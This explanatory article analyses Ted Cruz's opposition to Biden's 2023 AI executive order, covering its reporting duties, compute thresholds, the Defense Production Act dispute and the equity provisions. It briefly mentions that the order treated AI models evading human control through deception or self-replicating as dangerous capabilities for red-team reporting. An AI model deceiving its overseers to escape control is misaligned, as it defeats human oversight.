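# Ted Cruz's opposition to Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence

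## What the order required and where Cruz stood before it

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, was a leading opponent in Congress of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to govern the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Cruz was then the ranking member (the senior minority-party senator) of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He called the order regulatory overreach and a gift to large AI companies, and accused Biden of using it to write left-wing social policy into AI. In January 2025, Cruz became the committee's chairman and President Donald Trump revoked the order.

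The Senate Commerce Committee gave Cruz's objections some practical weight. It lists technology, interstate commerce and consumer issues among its subjects. AIP's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* also lists the science agencies it oversees, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes voluntary technical standards. In a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cited Senate rules that put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition regulator, under the committee, and demanded the number, titles and duties of the FTC's AI staff. A committee can hold hearings, ask for documents and rewrite or block bills, but it cannot cancel an executive order.

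### What a president can order without Congress

An executive order is a written directive from the president that binds mainly the departments the president heads. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it is based on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Private companies are outside the executive branch, so a president usually needs an existing statute to compel one to act.

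Biden relied on two laws for the order. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over private industry for national defense, supported the demand for reports from AI developers, though critics disputed that the law reached that far. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act supported planned rules on cloud-computing companies with foreign customers. White House officials accepted that wider enforcement would need legislation, as Texas Public Radio's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI* reported when Biden signed the order.

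A later president can also revoke an executive order by signing another, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, required agencies to stay within existing law and available funds, and it gave nobody a right to sue. Its definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators, including the FTC, so Biden could only encourage them to act. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) wrote in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that the order instructs the FTC to use its rulemaking authority. In fact, the order says the FTC "is encouraged to consider" doing so, and Cruz acknowledged the difference in a footnote to his 2024 letter.

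### The reporting requirement

*Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 tasks that the order set for over 50 federal bodies. Cruz's letter to the FTC quoted only a few passages from the order. Two were short phrases from the statement of purpose in section 1, and a third was a call for "rigorous regulation" in section 2(d). The others came from section 4.2(a), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that build the largest AI models and from owners of the largest computing clusters.

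These were companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). To qualify, a model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards for users.

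Such a company had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, what training it was doing or planning and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It had to say who held the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy it, and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team testing, deliberate attempts to make the system fail or do harm, and describe what it had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the company did not have to run any, but it had to report any results it had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

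Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to get a license or approval. Under this section, a company that filed its reports could train and release its model whatever its test results were.

The definition of a dangerous model involves a good deal of judgment, so Biden also set numerical tests, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

- For a general model, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.
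- For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations, a thousand times fewer.
- For a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that share one data center and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model on it.

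Developers usually estimate the operations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

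That total is just above the threshold, so the developer has to report. Trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same model would require 9 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold, though it would probably be nearly as capable. A cluster rated at exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 1.2 million seconds, about two weeks, to train the larger version at its theoretical peak. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, training would take about five weeks.

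In April 2024, Harris and Jaikaran cited estimates that no model trained to date had reached the order's general threshold, though OpenAI's GPT-4 came just under it. The reporting requirement therefore applied at first to planned models and the few companies that could pay for them. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which proposed adding the requirement to the department's regulations.

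### The work given to NIST

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI, aimed at "consensus industry standards." NIST had published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and Biden asked for a companion to it on generative AI, which produces text and images. He also asked for a similar addition to NIST's guidance on secure software, and for benchmarks to audit capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. He wanted red-teaming procedures too, with facilities for carrying them out. None of these documents would by itself require a company to do anything.

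The order also required companies to report red-team results "based on guidance developed by NIST", so NIST's choice of what to test would affect what they had to report. The order's definition of red-teaming is broad enough to cover a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but the interim list of subjects did not include discrimination.

Section 4.3 went further by directing the Department of Homeland Security to build the NIST framework into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. White House officials were then to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". R Street's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, an analysis from a think tank that favors limited government, warned that agencies could turn voluntary guidance into a "back-door regulatory regime". The phrase fits section 4.3 fairly well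 but the rest of NIST's work less well, and even a mandate for infrastructure would have needed a regulator with the legal authority to impose it.

### The equity and civil rights provisions

Section 7 consists almost entirely of instructions to officials. The Attorney General was to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights law where AI was involved, and to report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. The Departments of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture were to advise states and localities that use automated systems to run public benefits, including on appeals to a human reviewer. The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department was to publish guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements. Biden also encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring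 the firms they supervise to check lending models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups".

Much of this concerns "unlawful discrimination", which was by definition already illegal, but some of the wording goes further. The benefits provisions call for analysis of whether automated systems achieve "equitable" outcomes. "Equitable" and "disparities" both describe results, regardless of intent. Section 10.1(b), on the government's own use of AI, directs the White House budget office to set minimum practices for agencies, including, where appropriate, "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts". A disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for one protected group under a rule that is neutral on its face. Cruz's charge of left-wing social policy has to rest mainly on this language, since he said the government should enforce existing civil rights laws.

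### Binding rules and agency guidance

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector. Most of the order's provisions clearly do apply to the government, but a few, including the reporting requirement, apply to the private sector.

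| Provision | Who had to act first | Effect on a private company |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a), models and clusters | Commerce Department | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act |
| 4.2(c) and (d), foreign customers of cloud providers | Commerce Department | Duties to report foreign training runs and have resellers verify customers, once final rules existed |
| 4.1, safety and testing guidelines | NIST | Voluntary, apart from the link to red-team reports |
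| 4.3, critical infrastructure | Homeland Security, then White House officials and regulators | Voluntary unless a regulator mandated the guidelines |
| 7, equity and civil rights | Justice, Labor, housing and other departments | No new duty from the order itself; guidance, much of it on existing law |
| 10.1(b), government use of AI | White House budget office | Indirect, through conditions on AI that agencies buy |

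Guidance can still change what a company does. Ignoring the housing department's advice on tenant screening is not itself illegal, but the advice shows how the department interprets the Fair Housing Act, so a cautious landlord will probably follow it. An objection to this kind of pressure needs different evidence from an objection to compulsion.

### Cruz's position before the order

Cruz had taken an interest in AI well before most of his colleagues. On 30 November 2016 he chaired a subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office described it as the first in Congress devoted solely to the subject, while Route Fifty (2016) wrote that it was "billed as" the first. The invited witnesses included Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Cruz's opening remarks, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*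 (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz), were mostly enthusiastic. He cited a forecast that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, and he warned against ceding leadership to China and Russia. He did not argue against regulation, and he said Congress would need to consider the implications for privacy and should "begin to learn" about the technology.

By 2023 Cruz thought Congress had learned very little about AI. Nextgov's *Congress 'doesn't know what the hell it's doing' in AI regulation* (2023) takes its title from his remarks at a Politico event on 15 June, where he also joked that the median age in the Senate was "about 142". Six days later Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, launched a framework for AI legislation in a speech at CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank. He planned forums with AI experts that autumn to prepare the Senate to act.

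In July Cruz told Fox News that he opposed Schumer's effort regardless of its outcome. He said that Congress lacked "even the barest modicum of understanding" and was more likely to do harm than good, and that stringent rules would let China take the lead. But he also said that AI posed "real and serious threats" and that over the coming decades it was "certainly going to require a regulatory framework". At this stage he objected to the timing of regulation and to the competence of the people who would write the rules.

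He set out the position more fully on 12 September 2023, in a written statement for a subcommittee hearing. "Let's pause before we regulate," he wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, reversing the calls to pause AI development. He rejected licenses for AI, a new agency to oversee it, and compulsory impact assessments before it could be used, all of which he thought would be especially hard on startups. He preferred the lightly regulated internet of the 1990s as a model. He wanted Congress to look first at existing laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and agencies to enforce them "as written, without overstepping". He considered misinformation, discrimination and security real challenges but doubted that they called for new regulation.

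That week Cruz wrote to the FTC's chairwoman, Lina Khan, questioning the agency's authority to regulate AI. The FTC had used a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, to ask OpenAI about the data used to train its models, among other things. Cruz argued, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC's Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*, that the agency could act against unfair or deceptive practices but could not police the code and data behind AI systems without authority from Congress. He compared this to regulating cell phone design to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also argued that examining training data for "bias" or "misinformation" would mean policing constitutionally protected speech. Cruz told Khan in the letter that ChatGPT had helped draft it.

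Shortly before Biden signed the order, Cruz objected in a Bloomberg interview to requiring prior approval for AI innovations, according to Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023). That objection does not apply to Section 4.2(a), which required no such approval. His argument that the government understands little about AI does not clearly count against the order either, because the government might learn something from compulsory reports on what companies are building. His argument about authority applies much more directly. If the FTC needed a clear mandate from Congress before it could question OpenAI about training data, the Commerce Department presumably needed one before it could demand reports from every developer above a threshold Biden had set.

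## The objection to compulsory reporting by AI developers

Cruz objected to the order's demands on AI companies in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He called them "expansive, invasive, and novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted into law", and wrote that the order would chill innovation and protect "powerful and established AI companies".

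### What Cruz said about the Defense Production Act

Cruz said very little about the Defense Production Act itself. He did not name it in the letter to Raimondo or in his opening statements at two committee meetings on AI that month. He had also attacked Biden's AI policy in a 2024 op-ed, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", written with Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas. According to Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, they opened by praising President Clinton's "hands-off approach" to the early internet, which they credited with extraordinary economic growth.

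During an earlier debate on renewing the Defense Production Act, Gramm called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", as quoted in the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. Gramm's remark is not evidence of what Cruz thought.

Other Republicans attacked Biden's use of the Act directly. In January 2024 Politico reported that the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were campaigning against it. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Politico that "There's not a national emergency" on AI, in a passage reproduced in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*. Cruz cited the Politico article in a footnote to his letter but otherwise hardly addressed the Act.

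In the House, Cathy McMorris Rodgers complained that Biden had applied the Act to AI developers but had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor plants, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Nancy Mace chaired a hearing on the order in March 2024 and said that Congress "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House oversight committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

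### The legal argument

Critics argue that the Defense Production Act is meant to secure goods for national defense, mainly in emergencies, and that its power to collect information exists to serve that purpose. In their view, a standing duty on AI developers to report their work does not serve it, so Biden needed a new law. Mehra (2025) makes this case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, contains many of the replies.

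Mehra argues that the Act deals with shortages and other tangible needs. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers', and Title III lets him pay for new production capacity. AI is not in short supply. But Congress defined "national defense" much more broadly than making weapons. The current definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), includes "homeland security" and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

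In 1950 the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes computer systems. The stated purpose of section 4.2(a) of Biden's order was to ensure the availability of safe and reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". A report on whether a model can break into computer networks fits that purpose fairly easily.

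Rounds's point about emergencies is weaker still. The Act's stated aims, in a passage Mehra quotes, include meeting defense needs "during peacetime". In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would let presidents use Title I only after declaring an emergency, which would be unnecessary if the Act already required it.

Presidents have also used the Defense Production Act for many other purposes. Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into synthetic fuels. Trump used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden used it to relieve a shortage of baby formula. Mehra thinks the last two uses went beyond the law. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned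 the Act into a general-purpose economic tool. Earlier doubtful uses do not make a later one lawful, but Congress has renewed provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950 and has repeatedly widened the definition of national defense.

Section 705 of the Act, part of Title VII, lets the president demand reports and records from "any person" where "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Mehra argues that the words about enforcing and administering the Act limit the president to its main purpose of securing critical goods, and that Biden wanted the information for other reasons, such as labeling AI content and reducing discrimination. But those reasons come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2(a) of the order required information about training,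 security and dangerous capabilities. Mehra also quotes the wording on industry studies, which is probably the government's best argument, but says little about it.

The Commerce Department has long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a study of information technology supply chains that ended in February 2022. The department last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The Hill's opinion piece *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent* said Biden was probably relying on a "rarely used but very coercive provision", which is a poor description of section 705.

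The critics' objection to the length of the duty is stronger. Past surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time, whereas Biden required reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. The memo described this as unusual and potentially troubling, and noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime. But Bush's remark is not binding, and section 705 lets a president seek information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which does not suggest a limit of one request. The memo found the main public arguments against the order "legally dubious".

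Cato Institute testimony fairly described the reporting requirement as well beyond typical uses of the Defense Production Act. But the witness also said that developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming, whereas section 4.2(a) required them only to report test results.

Cruz was right that Congress never expressly enacted the reporting requirement, but the requirement could still have been lawful, because Congress often grants a general power and leaves the president to decide where to use it. A court might have required clearer statutory wording under the major questions doctrine, which makes judges reluctant to find powers of great economic or political significance in vague statutes. Mehra thought courts might apply the doctrine to executive orders as well as agency rules. The Supreme Court has since used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, according to Rozenshtein's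 *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

That ruling helps the critics, but tariffs cost importers billions of dollars, and Mehra had no figure for the cost of the reports. Mehra also expected courts to defer to Trump if he made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If that is right, a president can compel some reports from AI developers under existing powers, and the dispute is over which reports and for what purpose.

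No court ruled on the requirement. The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but nobody had sued by the time of the July memo. The department had not finalized its September 2024 proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal. The government would probably have won a lawsuit over a single survey of AI developers, but a lawsuit over the ongoing duty to report would have been harder to predict.

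### The policy argument

Cruz gave his fullest account of why he thought AI regulation was unwise at a committee meeting in late July 2024, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that well-connected AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, whose rules protect them from competitors. Cruz called this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs.

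Cruz had made a similar argument at a hearing earlier that month. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he blamed "hysterical, doomsday prophecies" for a regulatory plan that he said would make the United States lose its lead over China. In both statements he grouped Biden's executive actions with bills in Congress, so some parts of his argument apply to the reporting requirement much better than others.

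#### Whether the dangers were theoretical

At the later meeting, Cruz said, "Of course, these existential dangers are all theoretical." AI had not caused damage on that scale, but the reports were meant to show what a model could do before anyone used it to cause harm. A skeptic has reason to want that information too, since repeated tests that found nothing alarming would have given Cruz much better evidence for his view. Without such reports, the government depends on what companies choose to tell it. A 2026 article in Lawfare described AI companies learning what their models could do weeks or months before the institutions that defend against misuse could prepare.

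Cruz also conceded that Congress could already act against some risks, and his first example was "cybersecurity vulnerabilities", one of the subjects of the compulsory reports.

#### Whether the burden fell on startups

In his letter to Raimondo, Cruz quoted a warning that the order would stifle "new companies and competitors". The warning, which he took from a Reuters article, came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta.

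A rough calculation shows what kind of company could cross the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose that it achieves 40 percent of this in practice:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

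At $2 per chip-hour, a low price for the time, the final training run alone would cost about $140 million. A young company can raise that much, but it could then also afford to write the required reports. The cluster threshold was even higher in practice, at about 100,000 of these chips.

The startup argument is much stronger in biology. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, so on the same assumptions a company could cross it for about $140,000. In June 2024, the startup EvolutionaryScale announced a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold. Cruz did not mention biological models in his letter or in either statement. The general threshold would also have covered smaller companies as computing became cheaper, unless the Commerce Department raised it.

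#### Whether large companies gained

Regulation tends to favor large companies when every firm bears a similar cost, because a large firm can spread that cost over more sales. The reporting requirement mostly did the opposite, since it applied to the largest developers of general models and exempted small ones. Mehra accepts that the thresholds targeted the most computationally intensive models. The tech lobby also campaigned against the requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it benefited large AI companies.

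The capture argument is stronger when applied to the rules that might have followed. Mehra suspected that the government wanted the information mainly to design future regulation. Officials who know little about AI would rely on experts from the leading companies, and those experts could steer them toward rules that startups could not afford. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about later rules. Relying on voluntary rules has a similar problem. Government Technology reported that critics feared such rules would cede control to the companies developing AI.

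#### Whether China benefited

Cruz warned that overly broad regulation would drive "real innovation across the Pacific to China". As his main evidence, he said that the American and European Union economies were roughly equal in 1993 and that the American one was now nearly 50 percent larger, partly because Congress and Clinton had left the internet alone.

Kraus objects that the federal government brought an antitrust case against Microsoft and imposed privacy rules for children during the period Cruz praised, and that most major EU technology rules came long after American companies had become dominant. Kraus thinks Cruz has a stronger point about the 27 different national regimes European companies face when there is no EU-wide policy. There is also some evidence that regulation slows AI companies. In a 2025 survey commissioned by a trade association, 59 percent of small European tech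 businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American developers.

Little of this applies to a reporting requirement. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to wait for permission, so any delay would have come from preparing the reports. Mehra argues that compliance could still delay products, but does not estimate by how long.

### The letters on outside influence

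Most of Cruz's letter to Raimondo was about staffing. The White House had announced in April 2024 that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of the order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work. He suspected that agencies were using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, nonprofits and other organizations lend employees to the government and pay their salaries.

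Cruz gave two examples from press reports. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had helped fund the placement of associates in the White House science office. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, was paying the salaries of fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments. Cruz identified Moskovitz as a leader of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

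Cruz asked the Commerce Department to name, by 15 July, everyone working there under such programs and to describe their work. He wrote that his staff had already contacted the department but received no response. The request was reasonable, especially because agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office.

Cruz's conclusion that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside needed more evidence, because a donor who fears AI may well want rules that AI companies dislike. He had stronger evidence in the case of two officials who had worked for such companies. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had joined the AI Safety Institute at NIST, and Tantum Collins, formerly of Google DeepMind, was at the National Security Council. Cruz worried that officials with such ties might receive other companies' secrets. The Defense Production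 Act provides some protection by making most information collected under section 705 confidential and setting a fine of up to $10,000 for breaches.

In a November 2024 letter, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organization or other "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* includes long extracts from the letter. Cruz pointed out that the Centre's leaders were based in Britain and that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. The Centre was also hosting an AI safety conference in San Francisco with the British government's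 AI Safety Institute.

These facts show an attempt to influence American policy, but in the extracts Cruz cites only "research collaborations" with the British government's institute, not any instruction or payment from that government. He could still have argued that the Centre was the foreign principal and that its American branch or staff were its agents, but he asked for the Centre to register and did not clearly separate the two roles. His evidence of influence also had little to do with compulsory reporting, because the document he thought the Centre had helped shape, NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, was voluntary. Garland left office about two months later, when Trump became president.

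### The Trump administration and the Act

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth gave it until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I of the act in mind. Title I lets the government require a company to accept and perform contracts, which is far more coercive than asking it for reports.

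Rozenshtein noted the irony that Republicans had called Biden's milder use of the Act "overreach". He was criticizing the party in general and cited no statement by Cruz. A critic of Biden's order could consistently accept part of what Hegseth wanted, because making a supplier serve the military first is much closer to the Act's original purpose than collecting safety reports. But Hegseth's demand probably went further, because Anthropic did not offer anyone a version of Claude without those restrictions, and the Act does not clearly let the government order a product that a company does not sell. Anyone who thinks Biden needed explicit authorization from Congress should think Hegseth needed it too.

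That Friday Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools (Business Today, *Trump vs Anthropic*, 2026). The government also labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court over the label. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August (PBS News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on the company in military contracts (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

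Trump himself has claimed broad powers over AI under the Act, saying in September 2026 that it and other national security laws already allowed the government to rein in AI threats (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The Act is due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House bill that would restrict Title I to declared emergencies would also extend the Act to 2031. The bill would stop presidents from using the information power to collect sensitive personal data, but would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000.

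## The objection to the equity provisions

Cruz also believed the Biden administration would use concerns about fairness to control what AI systems say. At a July 2024 hearing, he complained that federal AI regulators and Biden's allies were talking about the need to stop "bias," "misinformation," or "discrimination" in AI. "That's code for 'speech police,'" he said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

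The objection is roughly that words such as "equity" and "bias" have no fixed meaning, so the officials who apply them can decide what they cover. On this view, companies will follow the resulting guidance even if it is voluntary, which is why Cruz called it "supposedly-optional". Officials could then change what a chatbot tells its users, or whom a screening tool selects, without a new law from Congress.

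None of the order's binding provisions restricted speech, although a later press release from the Senate Commerce Committee accused the administration of imposing "censorship-enabling restrictions" on AI. Cruz's better evidence was about the people involved. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) records that he wrote to the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in September 2024 to ask about its part in drafting the order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he claimed that those shaping the new AI rules had also helped the administration censor social media posts. He cited a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about government pressure on social media companies. But the Supreme Court had dismissed that case because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful.

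### Who said "woke AI"

Other conservatives had attacked the equity language before Cruz did. A week after Biden signed the order, The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Accelerates Leftist Domination Of New Technology* (2023) accused him of helping the left capture AI ideologically. The July 2024 Republican platform, quoted by MeriTalk, promised to repeal an order that "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

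In his 2024 statements on Biden's order, Cruz talked about "speech police" and censorship. The phrase "woke AI" came later in the dispute. Cruz's office used it in an April 2025 press release about a "woke AI nonprofit", but the letter quoted in that release does not contain it. Three months later, Trump put "Woke AI" in the title of an executive order.

### Disparate impact in a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses AI to screen 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups. The tool passes 500 from the first group and 300 from the second, so the pass rates are 50 percent and 30 percent:

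30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, or 60 percent

As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of disparate impact. To reach 80 percent, the second group would need 100 more people to pass, which would raise its pass rate to 40 percent.

Failing this test does not make the tool illegal. The employer can defend it by showing that it measures something the job requires. A rejected applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good method with a smaller gap. Congress wrote these rules into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

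An equity assessment compares pass rates between groups before the employer starts using the tool, and tries to find the cause of any gap. If the tool takes points off for time out of work, for example, the assessor would check whether time out of work actually predicts poor performance, and rerun the tool without that penalty. The ACLU of Oregon points out that an AI decision can look objective while disproportionately harming one group, and an assessment can reveal that harm.

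Cruz's side worries that an employer under pressure to reach the 80 percent threshold will choose whichever tool gives the right racial numbers. Federal law already limits this. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting test scores by race, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of its racial results. Still, advice to prevent disparate impacts could encourage an employer to go too far.

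His objection is stronger for chatbots than for hiring tools. A hiring tool has a pass rate, but an essay or a picture has no comparable number. If a user asks for pictures of doctors, a developer could aim for the actual proportion of women among doctors, aim for half, or accept whatever proportion the training data produces. Each choice affects the model's output, and an official who recommends one is influencing speech.

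In The Blaze's *Trump's AI vision*, Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, partly blamed Biden's order for the images of black Nazis and female founding fathers that Google's Gemini model had produced. But he dated Google's paper on the techniques involved to early 2023, months before Biden signed the order. He also criticized bias tests such as WinoBias, which checks whether a system assumes, for example, that a nurse is a woman, but researchers had published WinoBias in 2018. Gemini's images are good evidence that a clumsy correction for bias can produce falsehoods, but they do little to show that the government was responsible.

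### The committee meeting of 31 July 2024

Cruz tried to turn these objections into law when the Commerce Committee met to vote on a group of AI bills. The main one was the Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored by Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. It would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body set up after the order to test advanced models.

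A Forbes transcript of the meeting shows that Cruz began with NIST's new guidance on generative AI. He called the risks it listed "extraordinary" and named misinformation, environmental impacts and the "amplification and exacerbation of historical, societal and systemic biases". These were a narrow selection from NIST's twelve risks, which also included cyberattacks and sexual images of people who had not consented to them. Cruz called cybersecurity a risk that Congress could guard against, and his Take It Down Act, which was on the agenda that day, dealt with such images.

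Cruz argued that the bill would let the institute make NIST's framework the standard for regulating AI, and that there was "little doubt" developers would then have to assess their environmental impact. Cantwell answered that setting standards together with industry was the main reason the United States led in innovation. She had said at the start of the meeting that the bill put no new requirement on companies, and its text supports her, since it directs the institute to help develop "voluntary best practices". Later in the meeting Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a voluntary program for reporting AI's environmental effects but withdrew it because he did not have the votes. The committee was therefore unlikely to be close to approving a compulsory program.

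| Cruz's amendment | Result as announced |
|---|---|
| Bar compulsory environmental assessments of AI | Failed, 12–14 |
| Repeal Biden's order | Failed, 12–14 |
| Require Congress to approve agreements with foreign governments on regulating private-sector AI | Failed, 11–15 |
| Require written consent before taxpayers' data goes to a government AI research program | Failed, 12–14 |
| Limit enforcement of a separate AI accountability bill to critical infrastructure | Failed by voice vote |

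The first two votes followed party lines. In the debate on repeal, Cruz correctly predicted that Trump would rescind the order on his first day in office. Cantwell answered that nothing else before the committee involved the order, and that she wanted agencies to move faster on uses of AI such as weather forecasting.

The last amendment in the table divided the Republicans. The accountability bill, by John Thune of South Dakota and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, covered "high-impact" systems that make decisions about credit, employment or health care, so it could have applied to the hiring tool described above. Cruz said it might help the administration pursue policies that "the radical left wishes to use to censor speech". Thune agreed that Biden's order was the wrong approach but called his bill "light-touch". Its requirements for hiring and lending systems were far from censorship. Companies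 not already under similar rules would have had to report how they managed risk, without handing over their data.

### The equity amendment

Cruz did succeed with an amendment on equity, which received no debate or separate vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that Klobuchar's opening motion included two of his amendments in a rewritten version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, and that the committee passed the bill by voice vote.

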